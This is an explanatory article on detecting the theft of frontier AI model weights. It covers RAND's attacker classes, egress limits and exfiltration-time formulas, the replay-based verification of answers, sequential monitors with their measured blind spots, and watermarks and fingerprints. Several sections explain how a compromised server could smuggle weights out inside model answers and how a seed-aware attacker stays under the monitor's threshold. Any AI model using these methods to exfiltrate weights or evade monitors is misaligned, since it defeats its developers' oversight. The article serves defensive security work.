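# The value of detecting the theft of frontier AI model weights

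## What are model weights, and why might their protection fail?

Model weights are the numbers that training repeatedly adjusts to improve an AI model's answers. A large language model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, uses its weights in a very long series of multiplications and additions that turns a user's text into an answer. The weights and the model's architecture, which specifies how the calculation runs, are together enough to operate the model. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a study by the American research organisation RAND (2024), reports that the weights of a frontier model (one that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its day) fill terabytes of storage.

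Anyone who copies these files can run the model without its developer's controls. Much of the work on weight security concerns how to prevent exfiltration, the unauthorised movement of data out of an organisation's systems. Post-theft detection means noticing a theft at any time after unauthorised copying has begun, whether or not the copy is complete. It matters mainly because developers cannot yet reliably keep out the strongest attackers.

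### What a thief gains

Weights are the costly part of a model because they are the product of all the data, research and computing power that went into it. In 2024, RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. By December 2026, the most powerful models required billions of dollars of investment, according to ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026).

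A rival who wanted to rebuild such a model from scratch would need all of those inputs, but a thief with the weights needs only the model's architecture and the computing power to run it. RAND priced that computing power in 2024 at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a fragment of text; three English words make about four). The architecture is a far smaller secret than the weights. Many engineers have to know it, one of them could memorize it and take it to a thief, and a thief may be able to infer it from the structure of the weights.

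That low price does not make every use profitable. Serving a model to the public takes many AI chips, and in a short blog post, *Why Steal Model Weights?*, Banerjee doubts that a state such as Russia could undercut OpenAI with a stolen OpenAI model. Other motives look stronger. A thief can train away the safeguards and use the model for mass surveillance or weapons. Stealing a model that its developer uses internally but has not released might speed up a lagging country's AI research. A thief could also sell a copy to another government, though Banerjee suspects it would sell for little if freely available models are only a couple of months behind. In a talk titled *Security*, Thiergart (2025), who co-leads an industry group on protecting AI data centres, treats the loss of safeguards and of control over who uses the model as much more damaging than the loss of intellectual property.

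### The original stays where it was

"Theft" is a slightly misleading word because the thief copies the weights. The original stays on the owner's servers and the service runs as before, so an owner who does not look for signs of copying may never learn that it happened.

Anyone who holds a stolen copy of the weights can duplicate it for the price of some storage, so seizing one copy doesn't rule out others. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly.

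An incident at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, shows that misuse of a model is easier to stop when its weights haven't been stolen. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a few contractors at outside data-labelling firms exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a credential that lets software send requests to a model. They used it to reach models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable. The path stayed open for several weeks. Anthropic learned of it from an outside tip in April 2026, contained it within 90 minutes and closed it the same day. Closing the path ended the misuse because nobody had taken the weights and the model was still running on Anthropic's side. If the contractors had taken the weights, closing the path would not have stopped them from using their copy.

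### Distillation and research secrets

A company can also copy a model's abilities without access to its weights. In distillation, developers collect large numbers of another model's replies to prompts and train their own model to imitate them. Labs do this legitimately with their own models to get smaller, cheaper ones. American developers object when competitors do it to them, and Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) describes their efforts to stop it. The distiller still has to pay for training, and the imitation may fall somewhat short of the original.

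RAND lists distillation among the ways to attack weights because its study covers imitating a model as well as copying its weights. Detecting distillation has little in common with detecting copying, because a distiller can use the model as a customer, leaving signs in account activity rather than in files leaving a data centre. According to Tom's Hardware, some foreign developers avoid leaving even those signs by buying logs of conversations that other people held through legitimate accounts.

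Thieves may also target a lab's research secrets, the methods it uses to train better models for less money. These methods are valuable because they reduce the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance, which halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, a roughly threefold gain each year. According to *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), stolen weights give a thief a working model at once, whereas a stolen method is useful only after someone with chips, data and engineers applies it. The method can then improve one generation of models after another.

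Model weights and a developer's secrets overlap only partly. Weights reveal the architecture and perhaps some of the techniques behind it, but Banerjee expects them to reveal little else unless the developer trained the model on its own internal documents. Secrets are also much harder to monitor, because a researcher can give one away in a conversation, while terabytes of weights have to be sent over a cable or carried out on a device.

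### RAND's scale of attackers and defences

How well a lab protects its weights depends on who is trying to steal them. RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and listed 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to bribery and armed break-ins. The study sorts attacks into five classes of "operational capacity" (OC1 to OC5) and defines a security level (SL1 to SL5) to counter each. The budgets below are for a single operation.

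| Attacker class | Team | Time | Budget | Typical actors | Matching level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers | SL1 |
| OC2 | One capable professional | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Professional hackers working opportunistically | SL2 |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Several months | Up to $1 million | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | SL3 |
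| OC4 | 100 specialists with state resources | A year | Up to $10 million | Many state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies | SL4 |
| OC5 | 1,000 specialists, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | Top-priority operations of the most capable states | SL5 |

The definitions of the security levels are hedged. A system at SL3 can "likely" thwart the matching attackers, while a system at SL2 or SL4 can "likely" thwart only most of their operations. The wording for SL5 is weaker still, since a system at that level "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most of the matching attackers' operations. The budget column also understates a state's advantage. States keep spying tools and infrastructure from earlier operations, so the next attack costs them much less than it would cost a newcomer.

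Attackers can also try repeatedly. RAND estimates that the top cyber powers can each mount more than 100 OC4 operations a year. Suppose, for illustration, that a defence has a 95 percent chance of stopping any one operation. If ten independent operations target the same lab, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 percent. Attackers can choose their route too. Excellent network security does not help against a bribed engineer, and a lab that protects one copy of the weights well can still lose a forgotten copy on a weaker server.

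### Where the labs stand

The public evidence on how well labs protect their weights consists mostly of informed estimates and press reports. In May 2025 Thiergart guessed that most frontier labs were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, with a few perhaps trying some SL4 measures and others well behind. The same year, TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* described an outside study that found leading AI data centres vulnerable to exfiltration. The study's authors said it had circulated in the White House.

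*Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 policy analysis, rates the frontier companies' security at roughly SL3. It credits Anthropic with a few measures nearer SL4, including an egress limit, a cap on how much data may leave the systems that hold the weights. However, Anthropic enforces the cap in its network, and SL4 calls for enforcement in hardware.

In December 2026, the Financial Times reported on security assessments that put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. It attributed the rating to two unnamed people familiar with the matter, and Reuters could not confirm the story, as Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* noted. But Brianna Rosen, a former White House National Security Council official who has studied both companies' practices, told the Financial Times on the record that neither fully meets SL3. Anthropic, which has little reason to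 invent weaknesses in its own security, had conceded much the same in August 2026. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026), Anthropic's risk report that month said its security was not sufficient against sophisticated insiders or against state hackers using advanced techniques, and that no leading developer had reached the level required.

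A lab at SL3 should stop most criminals, but it has no good reason to expect to stop an intelligence service that makes a serious effort. A lab just below SL3 cannot be sure of stopping theft by its own employees either. SL3 may also provide less protection than it did in 2024, because AI now helps attackers. *Closing the AI Security Gap* reports that the time between discovering a software flaw and confirming a way to exploit it fell from 9.7 months in 2022 to 10 hours in 2026.

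None of this shows that anyone has stolen a frontier model from either company. As ynet's *חשש בארה"ב* pointed out, the Financial Times report contains no evidence that Chinese hackers have done so. But the lack of a known theft offers little reassurance, because according to RAND, most intrusions by advanced, persistent attackers last for years before anyone discovers them.

### Why SL5 is out of reach for a company alone

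In 2024 RAND said that achieving SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from the national security community. SL5 requires eight independent layers of security, compared with two at SL3. Hardware and software suppliers must be extremely reliable, or the lab must build the components itself. The weights must stay on a network with no outside connection except when the model is serving users. Some of the specialised hardware needed to serve users safely did not yet exist.

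That exception creates the difficulty, because a commercial model earns money by answering requests over the internet, so its weights have to be on machines that outsiders can reach, at least indirectly. Thiergart listed as an open question whether a lab could keep serving users at all at SL5.

Governments have resources that AI labs lack, such as classified intelligence about attackers and long experience of guarding secrets from foreign states, but they cannot simply share them. Thiergart considers American security clearances too slow for the industry, many of whose technical staff are not US citizens, and expects the usual government rules on compartmentalising information to reduce productivity too much. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes an attempt to develop an alternative, with more than 50 participants from AI labs, chip suppliers,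 data centres and national security drafting a roadmap and a standard. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national programme covering hardware, software, staff and facilities, so that the country can adopt SL5 if it needs to. According to AI Lab Watch, companies' published safety policies have aimed lower, at SL3 or SL4, even for powerful AI.

The experts RAND consulted disagreed about what the top security levels require. Some thought the SL3 measures would hold off every attacker. Others argued that no system could ever significantly hinder an OC5 operation. If they are right, detection will remain necessary regardless of spending on prevention. The study's scope excluded planning for the harm after a theft.

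### Four stages of a theft

In a theft of model weights, the thief breaks in, starts copying the weights, obtains a complete copy and then uses the model. The owner can detect different things at each stage.

During the break-in, the attacker gains access, for instance through a software flaw or a stolen password. An insider already has access and skips this stage. Catching an intruder at this stage still counts as prevention, because no weights have left yet.

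Post-theft detection starts with copying, and detection delay is the time from the beginning of unauthorised copying until the owner learns of it. The size of the files helps the defender, since moving terabytes takes time and can stand out. A patient thief may therefore send the weights out in small pieces. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) examines one such route, in which an attacker who controls a server that runs the model hides parts of the weights in the model's ordinary answers. The paper argues that any detection scheme forces this attacker to choose between copying fast enough to risk discovery and copying so slowly that the theft may take months or years, by which time the model may no longer be worth having. A detector can thus be useful even if it never raises an alarm, provided thieves believe in it enough to slow down.

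Once the weights have been copied, the owner can no longer interrupt the theft. The lab may still learn of it from evidence in its own records or from an outside tip. Otherwise the theft could go undetected indefinitely, because files stored on a disk in another country produce no signal the lab can pick up.

When a thief uses a stolen model, the developer has another chance to discover the theft, but only if it can observe the model's behaviour. Banerjee argues that a developer could easily recognise a stolen model that the thief released or offered to the public, for example by training the model beforehand to respond to a secret passphrase and then trying that passphrase on the suspected copy. A state has good reason to avoid this exposure, since being caught with a stolen American model would harm its diplomatic relations. It can instead run the model on its own machines for its own staff,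 where the developer cannot try the passphrase.

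## How can a theft be noticed before the copy is complete?

While the thief is still transferring the weights, the owner can cut the connection and prevent a complete copy. How long the owner has depends mostly on the size of the files and how fast data can leave the data centre.

### Large files leave slowly

Greenblatt (2024), in *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, proposed capping how much data a lab's servers can upload. Because the weights are so large, the cap could stop even an attacker in full control of those servers from getting them out, while still letting customers receive their answers. Such an egress limit would not stop an employee from carrying the weights out on a hard drive.

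A limit on how much data can leave a data centre over the network holds whatever method the attacker uses. As *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) explains, if only 10 gigabytes leave, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes. With a limit of 10 gigabytes a day, copying a 3.6-terabyte model would take at least 360 days, even if the thief used the whole allowance and left none for customers.

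A popular service has to send its customers a lot of data. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) imagine a service with 100 million daily users who each receive ten pages of text, which adds up to about 3 terabytes a day. The model in their example, which is roughly the size of GPT-4, takes up 3.6 terabytes. A limit on outgoing data that left room for all of this text would let a thief copy the model in little more than a day, if the thief could use the entire allowance.

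A developer can tighten the limit without hurting customers by compressing answers before sending them, because ordinary language compresses extremely well and weights generally compress less. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* also outlines a layered design in which the most capable models send only very short replies to a weaker model, which writes the full text for the customer. The advantage depends on how much more text compresses than weights, and Brown and colleagues found that weights compress further than engineers had assumed.

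### Limits that labs have announced

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the company's weights. It calls the limits preliminary and experimental, and gives no figure for them. Engineers had to work out what data was leaving the company's systems and how before they could introduce the limits, and this improved detection even before the limits were tight enough to stop anyone. The security systems can now block traffic when bandwidth use is unusual. Anthropic expected to lower the limits over time until a thief would find it very difficult to get the weights out before someone noticed, even after compromising many other systems.

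The same document puts state attackers who target the company, and insiders with access to the weights, outside the scope of these protections. These attackers are the best placed to copy the weights slowly.

Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, go further and put the limit on outgoing data in hardware, so that it holds even if nobody notices the attempt. Their design assumes that the weights are much larger than the output that has to leave. Where that isn't true, they call for other controls. Under *Security architecture*, a part of the same draft standard, any transfer above the limit has to travel on encrypted physical media, a serious complication for a lab that trains one model across several sites.

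According to SiliconANGLE (2025), OpenAI's internal systems now refuse internet connections by default, and some have no link to outside networks. Unlike an egress limit, which caps how much data can leave, these rules restrict where data can go. Refusing connections cannot protect a server that has to answer customers.

### A formula for the thief's chances

Brown and colleagues consider a thief who has already broken into a server that runs the model. The thief can send data out only inside the model's answers, to customer accounts that the thief controls. Copying the model then takes T days:

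T = (M × c) / (E × N × s)

M is the size of the model in bits, and c is the fraction left after compression. E is the amount of data each account receives per day, N is the number of accounts, and s is the share of that data the thief can use. If the owner has the same chance p of noticing each day, the thief finishes a T-day copy unnoticed with probability (1 − p)^T.

For a service that sends only text, the paper sets the model's size, M, at 2.88 × 10¹³ bits and each user's daily output, E, at 240,000 bits. It limits the thief to 200,000 accounts, or 0.2 percent of all users, assuming that a larger number would be easy to spot. If the thief can use a tenth of those accounts' output, they can move 4.8 billion bits, or 600 megabytes, a day. Copying the uncompressed model would then take 6,000 days, or more than 16 years. Compressed to 1/32 of its size, the model would take about 188 days.

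Brown and colleagues set p at 0.1 percent, which gives the thief about a 0.2 percent chance of finishing the 6,000-day copy but an 83 percent chance of finishing the 188-day copy. If p is 1 percent, the chance of finishing the 188-day copy drops to 15 percent. Whether the owner probably loses or probably saves the model therefore depends on p, which they call highly situational and do not measure.

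The kind of output matters even more than p. The paper gives daily amounts of data for services that also send pictures, sound and video, and putting them into the formula gives these times:

| What each user receives per day | Full-size copy | Copy at 1/32 size |
|---|---|---|
| Ten pages of text | 6,000 days | 188 days |
| The same, plus one image | 118 days | 3.7 days |
| The same, plus 30 minutes of voice | 5.9 days | 4.5 hours |
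| The same, plus 30 minutes of video | 3.7 hours | 7 minutes |

A lab that streams video from the machines that hold its weights would have almost no time to react to a theft. To avoid this, Brown and colleagues suggest keeping the language model on servers that send only text, and producing the sound and pictures elsewhere.

The right-hand column also depends on whether a model still works well at 1/32 of its size, a level of compression the paper calls extreme. Its tests used small open models and a standard exam of general knowledge on which guessing scores about 25 percent. Qwen2-1.5B scored 56.5 percent at full size, 54.9 at about 1/14 of the size and 48.4 at about 1/28. The larger Qwen2-7B fell from 70.5 to 48.5 at about 1/11, though it had much less retraining afterwards. Bigger models seemed to shrink more easily, but the researchers did not fully evaluate the biggest one they compressed.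 The 188-day figure may therefore be too low or too high for a frontier model.

Defenders can do little to stop a thief from compressing the weights. Brown and colleagues trained a model to resist compression, but this made theft only 3 to 10 percent harder, which would add at most 19 days to the 188 days. The defence they preferred, a hidden mark in the weights, helps only after someone finds a stolen copy.

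### Why the daily chance of detection would vary

The formula treats p as a constant, and Brown and colleagues acknowledge that this ignores the possibility that a more active thief is easier to notice. Under their assumptions, a thief who doubles the number of accounts halves the time the theft takes without becoming any easier to notice.

Suppose instead that p rises in proportion to the data stolen each day. A thief who works ten times faster then runs ten times the risk on each of a tenth as many days, so the chance of success stays at about 83 percent. Speed no longer helps, but compression still does, because a smaller file means less suspicious traffic in total. A real intruder probably faces both a risk that grows with traffic and a daily risk that doesn't depend on it, since an engineer might reinstall the server or read old logs on any day.

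The formula also treats each day's chance of detection as independent, but tools that cannot detect a certain kind of theft one day won't detect it the next. Suppose an owner thinks the tools are equally likely to have a 2 percent chance per day of detecting the thief or no chance at all, which averages to 1 percent. The chance that the thief finishes in 188 days is then 51 percent, compared with 15 percent if the daily chance of detection really is 1 percent. Doubt about whether the tools work therefore raises the thief's chance of finishing, and a lab can reduce that doubt by having its own testers try to get data out.

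### What an unfinished copy is worth

Brown and colleagues also favor the defender by assuming that a partial copy is far less valuable than a complete one. They therefore count every interrupted theft as a failure for the thief, which would make catching the thief on day 187 as good as on day 1.

If p is 1 percent and the copy takes 188 days, a thief caught before finishing will have copied about a third of the file on average. A third of a model won't run as it is, but a state with its own chips and engineers might be able to train replacements for some of the missing parts. A thief who keeps the first third can also come back for the rest if the lab is still using the same model.

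In the same paper, one layer of a 1.5-billion-parameter model worked inside a smaller model after brief training, though relearning the complete model from separate layers looked much harder. This is far from showing that half a frontier model is useful, but it is a little evidence against assuming that a stolen copy has no value until it is complete. If the value grows as the copy grows, detecting the theft in the first week is worth much more than detecting it in the last.

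### Three speeds of theft

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg et al.) sorts thefts by how long they take, because a theft's speed determines who or what can stop it.

- **Fast:** the copy is complete before any person can react. An attacker who controls 10,000 servers, for example, could have each of them send a ten-thousandth of the weights. Only an automatic block would help.
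- **Intermediate:** the copying takes days or weeks, so a security team that receives an alarm has time to investigate and intervene.
- **Slow:** the copying takes months or years, and the model may have lost its value by the end.

The defender wants to push thefts down this list. An egress limit does this by capping the total amount of data that leaves. The defender can instead reduce s, the share of that data a thief can use, by checking that the answers are what they should be.

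### Checking answers by running them again

The simplest checks use only the text. A filter can search for long strings of numbers or other odd patterns. *Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration* (Karvonen, 2024) proposes using a second language model to measure how surprising each message is and flag the most surprising ones. Such filters catch crude attempts, but Rinberg and colleagues expect a capable attacker to get past them with text that reads naturally.

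Inference verification is a stricter test, which checks whether the model would have produced exactly the answer the server sent. To write each token, a language model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. A starting number called the seed determines all of these random choices, so a second computer with the same model, prompt and seed should write the same answer. If a server alters its answers to carry stolen data, they must differ somewhere from the second computer's answers.

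The check works like this:

1. A gateway between the servers and the customers records every prompt and answer, together with the seed and the exact versions of the model and the code.
2. A separate, trusted server takes a random sample of these records and runs its own copy of the model on them. It reads each finished answer in a single pass, which uses the chips three to five times as efficiently as writing the answer again.
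3. At each position, the trusted server works out which token the seed prescribes and compares it with the token that the customer received.
4. If the differences exceed a threshold that the lab has set on honest traffic, the security team investigates.

Checking a sample is enough because stealing weights takes so many messages. If 1 percent of answers carry stolen data, a random sample of 460 answers has a 99 percent chance of including at least one that does. A sample of 12,460 has the same chance of including at least 100.

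Honest servers do not match perfectly either. Computers round their results, and the rounding depends on the order of the additions, which can change with the number of requests a chip is handling at once. When two tokens are almost tied, these tiny differences can change which one the model outputs. Rinberg and colleagues sent OpenAI's 4o-mini the same prompt 1,000 times with the same seed. At about 95 percent of the points in the resulting texts, every run that had reached that point continued with the same token. The figure was 99.8 percent for the open model Llama-3.1-8B on a machine the researchers controlled.

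A lab can reduce this noise by standardising its equipment. *EigenAI* (2026) describes a system built to give identical results every time. In its test, two machines with the same type of chip and the same software matched exactly across 10,000 runs, but results differed slightly between two different types of chip. A commercial service that runs many kinds of chips under changing loads would have to give up some flexibility to come close to an exact match.

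### A 200-fold slowdown and its conditions

Where some noise remains, the checker needs a rule for which mismatches to accept. Rinberg and colleagues give each token a score for how plausibly rounding could explain it. Tokens above a threshold count as safe. Those below it count as suspicious if they are among the model's top few choices at that position, and as dangerous otherwise.

This also puts an upper limit on how much data a thief could send undetected. If only one token would pass as safe at a given position in the answer, that position cannot carry any stolen data, and if two would pass, it can carry at most one bit. The limit is the sum of these amounts over all positions, and it holds whatever method the thief uses.

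The researchers measured the ceiling on four open models, using 500 real user prompts and answers of up to 500 tokens. For the largest model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, an attacker avoiding detection could use less than 0.5 percent of the channel, which makes the theft more than 200 times slower. For a one-terabyte model on a service that sends out about a terabyte a day, the minimum time rises from about one day to more than 200 days, which moves the theft from the fast class to the slow one.

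The result rests on several assumptions about what the attacker does not control:

- The checking server is honest. An attacker who has taken it over as well can make it approve anything.
- The gateway records everything that leaves, and nobody can change the records afterwards.
- The attacker cannot predict which answers the check will sample.
- The attacker cannot choose the seeds. If it can, many thefts become indistinguishable from honest output.
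- No data gets out by another route, such as the timing of the replies or a stolen disk.

These requirements are demanding because they assume an attacker has already taken over neighbouring servers. But they are easier to meet for a checking server than for the main service. The checking server does not have to be fast, so a lab can run simple code on it, keep it almost entirely offline and let it send out little more than its verdicts. A gap in the tests is harder to address. They left out speculative decoding, a common shortcut in commercial services in which a small model drafts tokens for the large one to accept or reject. The researchers only outline how the check might cover it.

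The paper gives two different false-positive rates, both for single tokens. Its abstract gives a rate below 10⁻², or 1 percent, while its introduction gives 10⁻² percent, a hundred times lower. If errors were independent, about 5 percent of honest 500-token answers would contain a flagged token at the lower rate, and 99 percent would at the higher one. At a service with millions of users, even the lower rate would produce more alarms than a security team could investigate if every flag counted as an alarm.

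The researchers left open how to combine the scores of many tokens into one decision, because the right way depends on whether the thief spreads the data over one customer's answers, many customers' answers, or everything from one chip. A companion paper, *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025), illustrates why some pooling is necessary. It uses the same kind of replay to find badly configured servers and needs batches of 5,000 to 10,000 tokens to do this reliably, so the check can verify the batch as a whole but not each answer in it. The paper's second method compares the model's internal calculations and can find some faults from a single token. But a compromised server could do the calculations correctly and then pick a different token, so the paper recommends using both methods where a lab needs the most confidence.

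### Adding up evidence across answers

A patient thief leaves very little evidence in any one answer. Pooling many answers helps, but repeated testing creates its own problem. A test with a 1 percent chance of a false alarm, run once a day, will raise at least one false alarm in 97 percent of years. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, offer a way to keep watching indefinitely without this build-up of errors. (Warr works at Anthropic and also co-wrote the two earlier papers on replay.)

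The monitor tracks where mismatches occur rather than simply counting them, because between 41 and 87 percent of honest answers in the test contained at least one. Rounding mostly changes the outcome of near-ties, so a mismatch where one token had a clear lead is harder to explain innocently. For each answer, the monitor records whether there was a mismatch where the lead exceeded a certain size. It does this for seven sizes, keeps a running total for each and averages the totals.

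Each total starts at 1. After every answer, the monitor multiplies it by

1 + λ(A − q)

where A is 1 if the answer contained such a mismatch and 0 if it did not. The number q is a cautious upper estimate of how often honest answers contain one, which the researchers calculated from 125 answers by a trusted server. The number λ sets how strongly the total reacts. The monitor chooses it from earlier answers only, and raises it when these mismatches have been more frequent than q.

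With q = 0.1 and λ = 5, the highest value the method allows for that q, an answer with such a mismatch multiplies the total by 5.5, and an answer without one halves it. On an honest server, at most one answer in ten has the mismatch, so the average factor is at most 0.1 × 5.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1, and the total does not grow on average. If a compromised server produces the mismatch in six answers out of ten, the total roughly doubles with each answer and passes 200 after about seven.

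The alarm goes off when the average of the totals reaches 200. If a gambler starts with one dollar, cannot go into debt and plays a game that is at best fair, the chance of ever holding 200 dollars is at most 1 in 200, however long the gambler plays. The same reasoning limits the chance of a false alarm to 0.5 percent, provided the researchers did not set q too low. They allow another 0.5 percent for that possibility, which brings the bound to 1 percent, however long the monitoring continues.

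The bound holds only while conditions match those during calibration. The lab has to measure q when it knows the server is clean, and then keep the same model, hardware and software and a similar mix of prompts. A software update or a change in what customers ask for can invalidate the bound. Commercial services change often, so a lab would have to recalibrate often, and each time make sure that no intruder was already inside.

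### What the monitor caught and what it missed

Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues tested the monitor on four open models against two simulated attackers. The weaker attacker does not know the seed, so it cannot tell which of its changes will look anomalous. The stronger attacker knows the seed and can make its changes resemble harmless ones, but it sends less data as a result. They ran the stronger attack at three rates. The table gives the share of attack sequences in which the alarm went off within 250 answers.

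| Model | Weaker attacker: median answers before the alarm | Stronger attacker, lowest rate | Middle rate | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 6 | 0% | 46% | 100% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 10 | 0% | 0% | 2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 9 | 6% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 14 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The monitor caught the weaker attacker every time, after a median of 6 to 14 answers, and never flagged honest traffic. Against the stronger attacker it was reliable in only three of the twelve cases and close to useless in eight. The two models on which it did worst produce more harmless mismatches, including some at points with a clear lead, which makes the attacker harder to detect. Both have a "mixture-of-experts" design, in which only parts of the model process each token, but four models are too few to tell whether the design is the cause.

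For comparison, Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues tested the 2025 classification by Rinberg and colleagues, which sorts tokens into safe, suspicious and dangerous. It came without a rule for when to raise an alarm, so they raised one at the first dangerous token. Against the weaker attacker, this rule missed every attack and raised an alarm on every honest sequence. It missed the attacks because this attacker uses only tokens that the model ranks highly, and those count as suspicious at most. The false alarms arose because rounding in honest sequences occasionally produces a low-ranked token, which counts as dangerous. The rule flagged most of the stronger attacks, but it also flagged at least 98 percent of the honest sequences, so an alarm was not evidence of theft.

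This is a failure of the alarm rule more than of the replay method, which both approaches share. It still weakens the practical claim of a 200-fold slowdown, because a thief faces that limit only if the lab also acts on an excess of suspicious tokens, and the 2025 work does not describe how to do that.

The successes should also be discounted somewhat, because the 1,000 sequences in each case were reshufflings of the same 250 answers. They show that the order of the answers hardly matters, but they are not 1,000 separate trials. The servers also handled only one request at a time. A busy commercial server would probably produce more harmless mismatches, which would give an attacker more cover. The tests favored the attackers in one respect, because both simulated attackers relied on probability data that some of the big AI companies do not give their customers. An attacker might manage without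 it, but more slowly.

Whether the attacker knows the seed makes the biggest difference in these tests. Labs can keep the seed on a separate machine and reveal it only after the server has committed to a token. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues do not count on this protection surviving a complete takeover, and treat the stronger attacker as a stress test.

The thefts that the monitor missed were very slow. The fastest one it never caught, on Qwen3-30B-A3B, carried about 0.03 bits per token. At that rate, a thief with the 200,000 accounts that Brown and colleagues assume would need about 60 years to copy their GPT-4-sized model, even if the model were shrunk to 1/32 of its size. This estimate mixes figures from different models and depends on the limit on accounts, but it leaves a wide margin for error. A monitor with many blind spots may therefore still be good enough against thieves who copy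 the weights themselves through a model's answers.

Small secrets could still leak quickly. At the same rate, a 256-bit encryption key would fit into about 8,400 tokens, or fewer than 20 long answers. Rinberg and colleagues point out that a thief may steal an encrypted backup of the weights from a less closely guarded system and then need only the key. Neither an egress limit on the main servers nor a check on their answers would then give the lab much time, so the lab has to watch its backups and keys as closely as the servers that run the model.

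## How can a stolen model be recognised once it is outside?

Even after a thief has a complete copy, the owner can still discover the theft by coming across the stolen model and recognising it. How much the owner can prove depends on its access to the suspect model. If it has the model's weights, it can compare them directly with its own, but if it can only send prompts, it has to judge from the answers.

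| Method | What the owner needs | What a positive result shows |
|---|---|---|
| Forensic watermark: a hidden mark that the owner placed in the weights | The suspect's weights | Which copy the suspect came from |
| Weight fingerprint: a pattern that the weights had anyway | The suspect's weights | The two models share an origin |
| Trigger phrase: a secret prompt that the model has learned to answer in a set way | The suspect's answers | The suspect probably descends from the owner's model |
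| Behavioural fingerprint: knowledge or habits that the model had anyway | The suspect's answers | The two models behave alike |
| Alarm-bearing file: a model file that sends a signal when someone loads it | A thief who loads it on a connected machine | Somebody has loaded that file |

### A mark that identifies the leaked copy

A lab may run the same model on thousands of servers. The copies are normally identical, so nothing in a stolen copy shows where it came from. A forensic watermark makes each copy slightly different. Brown and colleagues tested a watermark that spreads a 128-bit record over many weights in a single layer. In the paper's main text, the record holds the exact time and the origin of the copy, such as the data centre or server. The version in the appendix holds only a time, so the test may not have included a location.

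The marking works like this:

1. The software adds check bits to the record, so that it can recover the record even if later changes to the weights flip some of the bits.
2. It picks a secret, random set of R weights in the layer. For each bit, it also draws a secret pattern that gives every weight in the set a +1 or a −1.
3. It shifts each of these weights slightly. The shift is the sum of all the patterns, and a pattern counts negatively if its bit is 0.
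4. It takes out the part of the shift that lies in the direction in which further training would probably push the weights, so that training disturbs the mark less.

To read bit k from a suspect model, the owner computes

r_k = (1 / γR) × Σ W_j S_kj

where the W_j are the weights in the secret set, the S_kj are the pluses and minuses for that bit, and γ is the strength of the mark. The original weights have nothing to do with the pattern, so they mostly cancel out, while the shifts for bit k all add up. A positive total means 1 and a negative total means 0. At the strength the researchers chose, the shifts contribute about six times as much as the typical remainder from the original weights.

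An unmarked model would produce random bits, which have about a 1 in 3 × 10³⁸ chance of matching one particular 128-bit record. False matches are therefore a much smaller concern than missed ones.

Adding the mark took 0.1 seconds on an Nvidia A100 chip with the weights and sample data already loaded, so a lab could mark each copy when sending it to a server. Brown and colleagues then trained the marked model on another 1.2 million tokens. Fewer than 3 percent of the bits flipped, and the check bits restored the record without error.

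That is a short training run. The researchers did not test whether a thief could remove the mark on purpose, and they report no test against the compression method in the same paper. That method replaces the weights with a coarse approximation, then retrains the model on 50 million to 1 billion tokens, roughly 40 to 800 times as many as in the watermark test. The evidence is better for thefts of uncompressed weights, for instance from a stolen disk or a backup. If the mark survives, it shows which copy leaked and when the lab made it, which narrows the search for the thief.

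### Fingerprints that the weights already have

A lab that never marked its model can look for features that persist from the random numbers training started with. One is the order of the model's internal channels. This order is arbitrary, since swapping two channels throughout the model would leave its answers unchanged. Training adjusts weights only in ways that affect the answers, so it does not tend to rearrange the channels. A model and its descendants therefore share an order that an independently trained model would not have.

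Zhang and Goldstein (2025), in *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology*, turned this into a test called MDIR. It uses the table in which a model stores a row of n numbers, one per channel, for every token in its vocabulary. The test works out how the suspect's channels line up with the original's and gives the match a score c, which reaches n for an exact copy. For two unrelated models and any one way of pairing their channels, c is usually within a few units of zero. Because the test tries every possible pairing and keeps the best, it corrects for the number of attempts. The chance of a score this high between unrelated models is then at most about

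p = n! × exp(−c²/2)

The researchers tried this on Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open model with 896 channels from the Chinese company Alibaba. They discarded the model's vocabulary table, switched it to a different way of splitting text into tokens, and trained it further. For n = 896, the formula gives a meaningful result only when the score, c, exceeds about 102. After 1.6 billion tokens, the new table was still undertrained and the score was 94.5, too low to be meaningful. By 12 billion tokens, the score had risen to 325.9, which makes p about 10⁻²⁰⁸⁰⁶.

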